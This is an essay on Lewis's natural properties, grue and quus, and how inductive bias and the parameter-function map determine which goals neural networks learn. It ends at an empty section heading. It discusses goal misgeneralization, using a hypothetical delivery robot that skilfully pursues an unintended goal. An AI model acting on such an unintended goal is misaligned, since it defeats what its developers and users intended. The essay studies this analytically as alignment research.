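# Natural properties, inductive bias and the goals that neural networks learn

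## Why does training leave open what goal a network has learned?

Engineers who train a neural network choose its training examples and the score that training improves, but they do not directly choose the goal it ends up with. The examples usually fit several goals equally well, so something else has to determine which one the network learns. Philosophers had already faced a similar problem when they asked why a word stands for one property and not another that has matched it in every case so far. In the 1980s, the American philosopher David Lewis developed one answer, which relies on a difference among properties themselves. Natural properties, such as mass or charge, mark real similarities among things and figure in laws and causes. Others are gerrymandered, or arbitrary compounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the example of being electrically charged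 and not part of a fish. Whether this difference affects which goals a network learns matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people intend.

### Networks, training and goals

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as a camera image encoded as numbers, through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps to produce an output, such as a label, the next word of a text or a command to a motor. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, in advance. The weights start at random values, and changing them changes the function.

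The standard way to train a network, as in course notes from the University of Cambridge, is to search for the weights that minimise the average loss over the training examples. A loss function gives each output a number, with lower numbers for better outputs. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. It calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. The optimiser is the exact rule for making these steps. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, and a reward replaces the loss. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a reward function as assigning a number to each possible experience. Training shifts the weights towards behaviour that accumulates more reward.

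The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples are drawn from, together with how often each kind occurs. Situations outside that range produce no loss or reward during training, so they don't affect the weights.

On a behavioural view, a goal is a pattern in what a system brings about. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a network's behaviour as consistent with a goal when the network performs the corresponding task well in a given setting without further tuning. They require neither an inner representation nor a desire. They were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the policy of ascribing beliefs and desires wherever doing so helps to predict what a system does. But good performance could be habit, which psychologists have a way to test for. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that has learned its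 way to water in a maze. If the experimenter moves the water and the rat soon stops running to the old place, that is evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps running there has a habit.

Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor, hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a similar definition, on which a network plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for representations that guide action in a language model that writes computer programs. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier parts of a text to later ones) whose combined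 output encodes the next step of a task before the model starts to write it. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out at least part of the same step in C++ in up to 96% of trials. This is evidence that an internal state can steer action by varying means, but the steps came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show which lasting goals training instils. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

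In what follows, "goal" has a behavioural meaning, based on the rat example. A network has a goal if it reliably brings about some outcome, by varying means, across circumstances that include some absent from training. Internal representations count as evidence of a goal and help to explain it, but they are not part of the definition. This report uses a behavioural definition mainly because researchers can test the behaviour of networks whose internals nobody has decoded. However, behaviour alone can hide a goal, because an agent may fail at a task for lack of ability, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

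### The delivery robot

Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulated corridor with three doors: one red, one green, one blue. The robot earns a reward whenever it brings a parcel to the blue door, and only then. By an oversight, the simulator always puts the blue door on the left; the red and green doors swap places from one episode to the next. The starting point and the obstacles vary too, and after training the robot gets its parcel to the blue door every time. It is plainly not repeating a fixed sequence of turns. At least three goals fit everything it has done:

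- reach the blue door;
- reach the leftmost door;
- reach the blue door if it is leftmost, and otherwise the rightmost door (call this the mixed goal).

Now the engineers rearrange the doors.

| Doors, left to right | Blue-door goal | Leftmost-door goal | Mixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, red, green (in training) | blue | blue | blue |
| blue, green, red (in training) | blue | blue | blue |
| red, blue, green (new) | blue | red | green |
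| red, green, blue (new) | blue | red | blue |

An engineer who tested only the arrangement in the last row would catch a robot with the leftmost-door goal but would pass a robot with the mixed goal.

The reward was correct throughout training. If the robot now steers skilfully to the red door on the left, it has kept its abilities but pursued a goal nobody intended. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and researchers have produced it in real agents. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the full set of candidate goals the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent takes the best available action in each state it visited during training.

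That set is large even in this example. Three doors can stand in six orders, and training covers two of them. A rule assigns a door to each order. Training fixes the door for two orders and leaves three choices for each of the other four, so 3⁴ = 81 rules earn full reward in training. For any new order, 27 of these rules send the robot to the red door, 27 to the green and 27 to the blue. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output, so counting the functions that fit does not favour any output.

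More episodes of the same sort don't determine which goal the robot learns. In each of them the blue door stands on the left, all three goals lead to it, and a robot with any of them collects full reward, so gradient descent gets no signal that separates the goals. The same limit appears in much simpler learning. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve x² with small networks whose output consists of straight pieces. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the training range about eightfold. Outside that range, such a network can only extend its last straight piece, so the curve bends away from its output no matter how many training points fill the range.

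More varied training data can rule out some rival goals. A few episodes with the red door on the left would penalise the leftmost-door goal, which is the rival an engineer would worry about in practice. But if every training corridor was shorter than fifty metres, the data would still fit "the blue door in corridors shorter than fifty metres, otherwise the nearest door". Some rivals to the blue-door goal will always remain unless training covers every situation the robot will ever meet.

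### Grue and quus

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem a general form. He defined a thing as grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two hypotheses predict different colors for the first emerald found after t.

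Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on the vocabulary one starts with (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nelson Goodman*). Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before t and are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention t to define "green". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, and no grammatical or logical difference shows which is right. Goodman instead favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none. Entrenchment is little help with a newly initialised network, which has no past predictions, though a network trained on human writing is a less clear case. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*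 (2025) is a recent attempt to solve the problem.

The robot's mixed goal is grue with doors, and "if it is leftmost" does the job of "before t".

In 1982 Saul Kripke raised a problem about meaning that resembles Goodman's problem about prediction. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57, and define a function "quus" that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person had always meant quus, so the answer should be 5. The sceptic allows access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour, and asks which of those facts made "plus" mean addition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses, this is not a doubt about anyone's memory. The person's past answers fit both functions. Kripke argues that the person's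 dispositions do too, because people are disposed to add only numbers of manageable size, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only beyond that range. Lewis replied that addition is the more natural function and therefore the better candidate for what the person meant.

### Inductive bias and two candidate answers

Networks often generalise well, so something must narrow down which functions they learn. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method learn one function rather than another when both fit the training data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in nearly these terms in 1980, in a passage that Gordon and desJardins quote.

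A learner without any inductive bias learns nothing beyond its examples. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a learner that starts by treating every function as equally probable. Whatever data it receives, it still gives each of the k possible outputs at a new input a probability of 1/k. They also show how hard it is to justify a preference that seems obvious. Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18, and data that send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone would guess the function x, which sends 0 to 0. The function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits just as well and sends 0 to 9. Belonging to a small family of functions doesn't justify preferring x, because x belongs to the family of 361 straight-line functions, and Ebtekar and colleagues build a family around the second function that also has 361 members.

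A learner's bias may be a bad one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that, for any set of examples, at least one generalisation that fits them gets every new case wrong, and a learner could be biased towards that generalisation.

The preference for one goal over another may come from the world itself. Blue doors resemble one another, while the doors that satisfy the mixed goal have little in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who believe in naturalness hold that the more natural property would still have been more natural if intelligent life had never existed. A goal that follows one of the world's own divisions would then have an advantage over a goal that cuts across them. Critics deny that properties have an objective ranking of this kind and think the supposed ranking reflects human purposes. Even if the ranking is objective, it is most useful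 for explaining why a network would favor "blue" over the mixed goal. It gives much less guidance on the choice that mattered in the corridor, between "blue" and "leftmost", because neither is anywhere near as natural as mass or charge.

The other possible answer is that the learner's bias alone determines which goal it learns. Shah and colleagues say that when two functions fit the training data, which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights. An architecture that discards colour in its first layer cannot produce a robot that seeks blue, however real a property blueness is. Most architectures could learn either goal but will learn one more easily, and a different architecture might learn the other more easily from the same doors and rewards. Those who think the world also plays a part can reply that it helped shape the bias, since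 engineers keep the architectures that have worked in it. Ebtekar and colleagues deny that past success can justify a bias, because their counting argument applies equally to the step from past learning problems to the next one. But their argument is about justification and doesn't settle where the biases of present networks came from.

### Cause and correct description

The two answers may address different questions, in which case they need not conflict. The causal question is what caused the robot to acquire one goal rather than another. Engineers can investigate it by retraining the robot from other initial weights or with another architecture, then rearranging the doors and seeing where it goes.

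Once training has fixed the robot's weights and dispositions, the question of correct description is what makes it right to say that its goal is the leftmost door. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how one would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes, and whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits the system.

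More testing can resolve some of these doubts, since an experimenter learns something when a mouse ignores a replacement piece of cheese, but it cannot resolve all of them. Two engineers could agree on the robot's entire training history and on what it would do in every corridor its battery allows it to cross, yet disagree about its goal. One holds that the goal is the leftmost door. The other holds that it is the leftmost door in corridors the robot can cross and the rightmost door in longer ones. This is the same problem as quus, with the battery in place of the limits on human addition, and no training run or door test will distinguish the two descriptions. Naturalness could still favour the first engineer's description even if it had no influence on gradient descent. Conversely, an experiment that traced the robot's behaviour entirely to its architecture and optimiser would answer the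 causal question but would not settle the engineers' disagreement.

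## What did David Lewis mean by natural properties and eligible content?

The two engineers disagree about corridors too long for the robot to cross, so they can't settle the dispute by testing its behaviour. Lewis thought that anyone who interprets a person is in the same position. Everything a person does and would do leaves open what they believe and want, unless some contents are better candidates than others from the start. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, introduced natural properties to distinguish the better candidates, among many other uses. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, applied them to the meanings of words.

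### Natural properties and their degrees

For Lewis, a property is any class of things, actual or merely possible, and to have the property is to belong to the class. The members need nothing in common, so a class made up of three spoons, a glacier and the moons of Saturn is as much a property as being a donkey.

Properties in this sense can't explain similarity, because any two things, whether perfect duplicates or a spoon and a glacier, share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* adds that if a thing changes whenever it gains or loses such a property, then everything changes all the time. Lewis therefore singles out a small elite of natural properties. Sharing them makes things resemble each other, and they matter to what things can cause (he thinks very unnatural properties are causally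 idle). He leaves it to physics to discover the perfectly natural ones, and his examples are mass, charge and the quark features that physicists call colour and flavour.

Lewis doesn't say what makes a property natural. The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong believed in universals, entities wholly present in each thing that has them, and a perfectly natural property could be a class whose members all share one universal. Naturalness could also be an unexplained basic fact, or one could try to define it through resemblance. Lewis insists only that the difference between natural and unnatural properties is objective, and he would prefer it to come in degrees. Perhaps no single universal corresponds to being metallic, but a close-knit family of universals might, which would make "metallic" fairly natural. *Putnam's Paradox* ranks some classes from most to least natural, starting with the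 silver things, followed by the metal things, the green things and the grue things. Even the grue things are more natural than the countless classes whose members are a complete jumble.

Lewis explains degrees of naturalness in terms of definitions. Long chains of definitions connect cats, pencils and puddles to the properties of fundamental physics, and a jumbled class would need a far longer chain. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, measures a property's degree of naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in a language that contains only predicates for perfectly natural properties and logical words such as "and", "not" and "every". Higher numbers mean less natural properties. As a toy measure of length, Williams counts connectives. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0, and the property of having both scores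 1 because its definition contains one "and".

The toy measure shows how Lewis would break the symmetry between green and grue. Suppose that the shortest definition of green contains *g* connectives, that of blue *b*, and that of "examined before *t*" *e*. The obvious definition of grue is "green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*". It uses "examined before *t*" twice and adds four connectives, for a total of *g* + *b* + 2*e* + 4. Someone might find a shorter definition, but it is hard to see how it could be shorter than the one for green. Goodman pointed out that "green" is as awkward to define from "grue" and "bleen" as "grue" is from "green" and "blue". This no longer matters, because definitions must start from the perfectly natural properties, whatever language the speaker uses.

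Lewis needed the same restriction in his theory of laws of nature, which says that the laws belong to the system that best combines simplicity and information. As Williams recounts, without a privileged language anyone could invent a predicate F that applies to things exactly when the whole of physics is true. The short sentence "Something is F" would then imply all of physics.

Nobody has written out a definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge, or settled how to measure the length of such a definition. In a letter of 1983, quoted in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, 2019), Lewis admitted that he had left out the details because he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions to offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an entirely open question whether the proposal succeeds. The ranking is easiest to believe at its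 extremes, but most goals lie in the middle, where it may not favour the answer one would like. According to the encyclopedia, spatial and temporal relations are the only relations Lewis was sure were perfectly natural. Being the leftmost door is largely a matter of spatial relations, whereas a definition of blue would probably have to mention surfaces, light and perhaps human eyes. If Lewis's measure separates the delivery robot's two simplest goals at all, it could therefore favour the leftmost door, which is not the goal anyone intended.

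### Eligibility against fit

Lewis first applied the ranking to a puzzle about what words refer to. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that a theory that passes every possible test can't be false. On Lewis's reconstruction, Putnam assumes that words refer to whatever makes our total theory of the world true. If the theory wrongly includes "all cats purr", we can make that sentence true by letting "purr" stand for a different class that contains every cat. Since a word can stand for any class, some assignment of classes to words will make almost any consistent theory true of almost any world, provided the world contains enough things.

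Lewis found this conclusion incredible and rejected the assumption behind it. He argued that something besides the truth of our theory must limit what words can refer to. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he located this limit in the things referred to. Some properties, because they are natural, are more eligible than others to be what a word means. Putnam had anticipated such proposals and argued that any limit a philosopher proposes is just more theory, whose words can be reinterpreted like all the others. Lewis replied that words must actually refer to eligible things, whether or not anyone has ever said so. It is not enough for an interpretation to make the sentence "words refer to eligible things" true.

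For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between the eligibility of what the words refer to and the truth of what people say. Words can therefore refer to things that are not very eligible. "Grue" has a definition and refers to grue things despite their low eligibility, and people had words for cats and stars long before they had any for the colour of quarks. If only eligibility counted, "cat" might have meant some property of quarks all along, and nearly everything anyone had ever said about cats would have been false. Lewis did not say exactly how to weigh eligibility against truth, and he accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. He conceded, for instance, that W. V. Quine's alternative referents for "rabbit", such as undetached rabbit parts, are at most a little less eligible than rabbits.

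### How to swap beliefs and desires without changing behaviour

In both papers, Lewis warns that Putnam is wrong to start with what words mean. Lewis thought it better to explain first what thoughts are about, and the end of *New Work* discusses thoughts directly. The argument there matters more for goals than anything he says about words, because it concerns desires and applies to creatures without language.

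Lewis wants to say which beliefs and desires a subject's inner states are, given the known causes and effects of those states. He represents an interpretation as a pair of functions. The credence function C gives each possible world a probability, and after receiving any evidence, the subject's new beliefs are C conditional on that evidence. The value function V gives each world a number for how desirable the subject finds it. Together, C and V rationalise behaviour if no alternative has a higher expected value, given the evidence. The pair fits the subject if, for every possible course of evidence, the subject would behave in a way that C and V rationalise.

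This test is demanding because it covers all the evidence the subject might have received as well as the evidence they did receive. Lewis shows that very different interpretations can still pass it. He calls two worlds equivalent if they are alike in the subject's evidence and behaviour, however much they differ in other ways.

Suppose that a woman plants an oak, knowing that she will die long before it is full-grown. In one world the grown tree shades the village square. In another its roots break into the village well and foul the water. The difference appears only after her death, so her evidence and behaviour are the same in both worlds, which makes the worlds equivalent. For simplicity, assume that these are the only possibilities if she plants the tree.

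| If she plants the oak | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The tree shades the square | credence 0.9, value 10 | credence 0.1, value −10 |
| The roots foul the well | credence 0.1, value −10 | credence 0.9, value 10 |
| Expected value | 9 − 1 = 8 | −1 + 9 = 8 |

If leaving the ground bare is worth 3 to her, both interpretations rationalise planting. On the perverse one, she is nearly sure that the tree will ruin the well, and she wants it to. If the interpreter had swapped only the values, planting would have had an expected value of −8, and the interpretation would not have rationalised it. Because the credences change too, the mistake about her beliefs exactly offsets the mistake about her desires. Her telling everyone that she is looking forward to the shade doesn't rule out the perverse interpretation, because speaking is also behaviour, and an interpreter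 who has twisted her beliefs can also twist what she believes her words mean.

In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Brian Weatherson gives a general recipe for reinterpreting a subject's beliefs and values. He takes a function *f* that pairs off worlds in which the subject has the same evidence and behaves in the same way, and defines a new credence and a new value by C′(*f*(*w*)) = C(*w*) and V′(*f*(*w*)) = V(*w*). Every action keeps its expected value, because the sum contains the same products in a different order. If *f* swaps worlds where all emeralds are green with the nearest worlds where all emeralds are grue, then a subject who is confident that emeralds are green on the old interpretation is equally confident that they are grue on the new one.

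Lewis admitted that he had simplified drastically by leaving out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logic. He could only conjecture that including them would make no difference. Schwarz (2013), in *Against Magnetism*, notes that Lewis's argument also assumes Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which even a complete record of hypothetical choices doesn't determine a unique set of beliefs and desires. In Leonard Savage's version it does, but Savage's proof requires that the subject can choose among acts that attach any outcome to any state of the world. The woman with the oak would need options such as "a pleasant surprise tomorrow if the tree will one day foul the well, and nothing otherwise". Nobody has such options, and Schwarz presumes that Lewis would have rejected Savage's idea of an act as too permissive.

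### Long life, and adding

Lewis concluded that if behaviour can't rule out the perverse interpretation, interpretation needs other principles, which he called principles of charity. A correct interpretation gives the subject attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that life. The beliefs need not be true, because someone who has always been deceived will reasonably believe falsehoods. Lewis brings in natural properties here. Charity presumes that people believe emeralds are green, not grue. It also presumes that they have a basic desire for long life, rather than a desire for long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

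Anyone who knows that they were born on a Tuesday would make the same choices with either desire. But fit also covers how they would respond to evidence they never receive, such as a newly found birth certificate with a different date, so an interpreter who ascribed the odd desire might have to add some odd beliefs to hide the difference. The swap shows how beliefs can do that. Both desires then fit the same behaviour, and Lewis chooses the desire for long life because it has the more eligible content.

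Lewis treats the sceptic about "plus" in the same way. A schoolchild who sees a plus sign intends to add, not to "quadd", Lewis's verb for working out quus. The child's dispositions may not settle this, since a child given two enormous numbers might give up and complain. Lewis endorses what he calls the naive answer, that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big and someone who quadds does not. He says that justifying this answer takes a theory on which all cases of adding really are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not. Adding is much less natural than unit charge, but quadding is less natural still, because its definition needs an extra disjunction. Lewis is comparing two things people do, and a note in *Against Magnetism* corrects the widespread report that he ranked the abstract mathematical function of addition above its rival.

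A person can intend to quadd, but it takes effort. Lewis imagines someone who decides it would be fun to tease the philosophers by quadding from now on, and says so. The decision makes "intends to add" a poor fit, which outweighs its advantage in eligibility. Without some such positive evidence, the person counts as intending to add by default. On Lewis's view, the sceptic is therefore wrong to demand a fact about the person that favours addition, because it is enough that nothing about the person favours either interpretation.

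### Eligibility is not a fact of psychology

On the last page of *New Work*, Lewis denies that the eligibility of what we think about is a contingent fact of psychology. On that reading, people's thoughts would tend to settle on natural properties, so an interpreter who guessed at natural contents would usually be right. Lewis also denies that interpreters boldly assume this eligibility without evidence, and he rejects the reverse proposal that certain properties count as natural because people happen to think about them.

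Lewis finds the same error in all three. Each assumes that we could first work out what people think, treating all properties as equally good candidates, and then check how natural the results are. But the swap shows that too many interpretations would then fit for there to be any results to check. Without a presumption in favour of eligible content, the question of what someone wants has no answer. Lewis compares this with his theory of laws. A regularity is a law because it belongs to the system that scores best on simplicity and information, so it is no surprise that laws are simple. Likewise, the content of a desire is just whatever a high-scoring interpretation assigns to it, and naturalness is part of the score. This is why he writes, "It's not that we're built to take a special interest in natural properties".

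Lewis's eligibility helps determine which goal a robot has, given its dispositions, but it doesn't influence which dispositions the robot learns. Philosophers later called natural properties "reference magnets", which misleadingly suggests such an influence. Suppose that gradient descent produced a delivery robot that acted on the mixed goal in every corridor anyone could build. Lewis's theory doesn't imply that this was unlikely, and the robot's trips to the rightmost door whenever the blue one was not leftmost would be just the kind of positive evidence that defeats the presumption for a simpler goal. Where the robot has no dispositions, as in corridors longer than its battery allows, the more eligible goal is the correct interpretation by default, however the robot came by its weights. So one can accept everything Lewis says in these pages and still have no reason to expect that networks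 learn natural categories, because he offers no argument about learning here.

### Did Lewis believe in reference magnetism?

Reference magnetism is the view that, among meanings that fit the use of a word equally well, the more natural one is correct. Most philosophers take it to be Lewis's own view, but Wolfgang Schwarz has argued since 2006 that it was not. (Whether the view is true is another matter, and Chalmers and Williams (2007) have both raised objections to it.)

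In *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, Schwarz (2006) points to the theory of language that Lewis had developed since the 1960s. On that theory, "it's raining" means what it does because people have a convention of saying it only when it is raining, and each expects this of the others. Naturalness affects meaning only indirectly, through the beliefs and intentions that make up the convention, except in sentences too long and complicated for anyone to use. If naturalness directly affected what words mean, a word could have a meaning that no speaker knows about. For example, someone could introduce the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration, and the word might then mean only the members of the administration, because they form a much more natural class. Schwarz concludes that in *Putnam's Paradox* Lewis was defending a theory he didn't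 hold.

Janssen-Lauret and MacBride cite Lewis's letters. In 1988 he wrote to Peter Forrest, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", where "inegalitarian" means that some properties outrank others and "descriptivist" means that words refer to whatever makes our theory true. In 2001, the year he died, he told Mary Kate McGowan that fairly determinate content, in thought or language, requires reference magnetism. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride also deny that Lewis had an older theory that magnetism could contradict. Conventions settle when whole sentences are true, but in the 1970s Lewis said he had no good account of what settles the reference of the single words in them, and magnetism filled that gap. On the point about the cat, they observe that Lewis signed *Putnam's Paradox* himself and always referred to it in the first person.

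Schwarz was not persuaded, and replied on his blog in July 2019 in *Lewis on magnetism*. He says that most of the letters discuss Putnam's puzzle, and that Lewis did think magnetism was a good answer to the puzzle on Putnam's terms. Schwarz also doubts that conventions and magnetism can jointly determine meaning. In the comments, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride replied that they can, because Lewis would consider only referents that agree with the conventional truth conditions. Schwarz then imagined a community with misleading evidence that birds breathe fire. By convention, their sentence "all birds breathe fire" is true only if all birds breathe fire, so it is false. But according to magnetism, words have natural referents that make the community's theory true, so "breathe fire" might refer to breathing with air sacs. The sentence would then be true given what its words refer to, but false by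 convention. Requiring referents to agree with the conventional truth conditions, if Lewis accepted that requirement, would exclude the air sacs. Schwarz also cited what he considered the best evidence against his own reading, a 1993 footnote in which Lewis calls some things more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought". He was 80 to 90 per cent confident in his overall interpretation.

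The letters make it hard to believe that Lewis regarded magnetism as someone else's theory, though Schwarz is right that several of them are replies about Putnam. This dispute matters little for goals, because both sides agree that Lewis took naturalness to constrain the content of beliefs and desires, a view Janssen-Lauret and MacBride call content magnetism.

They might still differ over how much it contributes. Schwarz suspects that one could drop it from Lewis's theory of mind without much loss. Lewis also held that people don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Naturalness doesn't rule out that desire, since a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. We rule it out because we presume that other people want roughly what we want. Schwarz suggests that the same presumption would rule out most of the gerrymandered desires too, such as wanting mushroom soup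 that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. His suggestion is plausible for people, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to interpret a machine, because the presumption depends on the interpreter and the subject being alike.

### M-natural and E-natural properties

Weatherson agrees with much of Schwarz's account but gives naturalness a firmer place in it. He says naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, which in turn affects charitable interpretation. Charitable interpretation determines the contents of minds, and those contents determine the meanings of words. Naturalness affects meaning only through these steps, so "use plus naturalness" is a handy rule of thumb for the meaning of a single word but fails as a general theory. Weatherson thinks this reading also protects Lewis from Williams's objection.

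If naturalness enters through what is reasonable, it matters which kind of naturalness is meant, and Weatherson finds two in Lewis. M-natural properties have a metaphysical role: they make for objective similarity between things and appear in the laws of nature. E-natural properties are the ones it is reasonable to generalise from in induction, without first having evidence that doing so is safe. Weatherson argues that no single ranking of properties serves both purposes, although Lewis wrote as if one did.

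Colours are his example of properties that are E-natural without being particularly M-natural. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably expect the next one to be green. But two green things, such as a frog and a painted door, may have very little else in common, and green has no important place in the laws of physics.

Weatherson's example on the other side is electrons. Being an electron is about as M-natural as a property can be. Someone who knows this can measure the mass of one electron and draw a conclusion about all the rest. But Weatherson can't see how that inference would be reasonable for a person who had no idea that electrons form a natural kind. So even when a property is very M-natural, people who don't know that may have no good reason to generalise from one instance of it.

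| Property | M-natural: makes things alike and figures in laws | E-natural: reasonable to generalise from without special knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| being an electron | highly | no, only once one knows that it is natural |
| being green | not particularly | yes |
| being grue | even less | no |

Weatherson draws this conclusion somewhat tentatively at first, then supports it with a feature of Lewis's own theory. For Lewis, to believe something is to take oneself to have a property. To believe that all emeralds are green, for example, is to take oneself to have the property of living in a world where all emeralds are green. Neither this property nor that of living in a world where all emeralds are grue makes the things that share it significantly similar, since everything in such a world has it, even things as different as frogs and glaciers. The two properties therefore differ little or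 not at all in M-naturalness. But it takes far less evidence to reasonably believe that one lives in the first kind of world. If naturalness is to explain why a person who has seen many emeralds believes that they are green and not grue, it must be E-naturalness.

Weatherson argues that everyone needs E-natural properties of some kind, because without them a thousand green emeralds would equally support predicting that the next one will be green, blue, red or purple. Ebtekar and colleagues reached the same result by counting functions. But the argument shows only that some properties must be better to generalise from than others, not that the world itself determines which ones. Weatherson mentions that a property might be E-natural because it belongs to a cluster of features that tend to keep one another in place, as the features of a biological species do. He also mentions that E-naturalness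 might depend on how human beings in fact generalise.

The last option would change Lewis's theory considerably, as Weatherson acknowledges. A creature's desires would depend partly on the habits of human learners, but Lewis wanted a ranking that was independent of anyone's psychology. Someone who takes this option can't also say that long life is the more eligible object of desire no matter who is interpreting.

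Even then, "E-natural" would still be an evaluative term. It applies to properties that are reasonable to generalise from, and learners are not always reasonable. A robot that has seen a thousand blue doors on the left may generalise from a property that no sensible person would have chosen. Saying that the property isn't E-natural would criticise what the robot learned without explaining how it learned it.

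## What decides which fitting function gradient descent finds?

The count that gave the red, green and blue doors 27 rules each treated every rule as equally likely, so it couldn't explain why a trained robot goes to one door rather than another. An explanation has to start with how a network's weights determine its function. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others.

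### Random weights do not give random functions

The imbalance already appears in a single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from two such inputs to one such output. If someone draws all three numbers evenly from the range −1 to 1, the neuron gives the same output for every input in 26 out of 48 draws on average. Only two of the 16 functions do that, and they would account for 6 out of 48 draws if every function were equally likely. The function that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 comes up in 1 out of 48 draws on average.

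Researchers call the correspondence between weights and functions the parameter-function map. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write P(f) for the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function f, and give the bound

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the complexity of the function f, which in theory is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its outputs. The constants a and b depend on the architecture and on how the weights are drawn, but not on f. The sign ≲ means the bound holds approximately. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function may still be improbable.

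Nobody can compute K exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Mingard and colleagues estimate it for functions of 7 bits, which have 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. They list a function's outputs for all 128 inputs in a fixed order and run a Lempel-Ziv compression method on the resulting string of zeros and ones. The method builds a dictionary of patterns in the string, and a repetitive string needs few entries. The estimate therefore depends on the order of the inputs and misses any regularity that doesn't show up as repetition, though Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures.

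There are 2¹²⁸ functions from 7 bits to 1 bit, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and nearly all of them are complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons. With initial weights of moderate size, the probability of each function fell as 2^(−K), which cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so simple and complex functions came up about equally often.

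They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. As the earlier counting argument implies, a learner that picks one of these uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

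Networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing weights at random until one draw fits the data, so P(f) matters only if the two methods give similar results. Mingard and colleagues argue that they do, to a first approximation. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a perfect fit to the training data S changes the probability of each function that fits from P(f) to P(f)/P(S) and that of every other function to zero, so the functions that fit stay in the same proportions as before. Using this rule and the error rates of functions close to the target, they predicted how complex the functions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples) would be. The predictions were close for three targets and several sizes of training set. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) ties the approximation to very wide networks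 and examines how it breaks down as networks start to learn new internal features.

### What the architecture contributes

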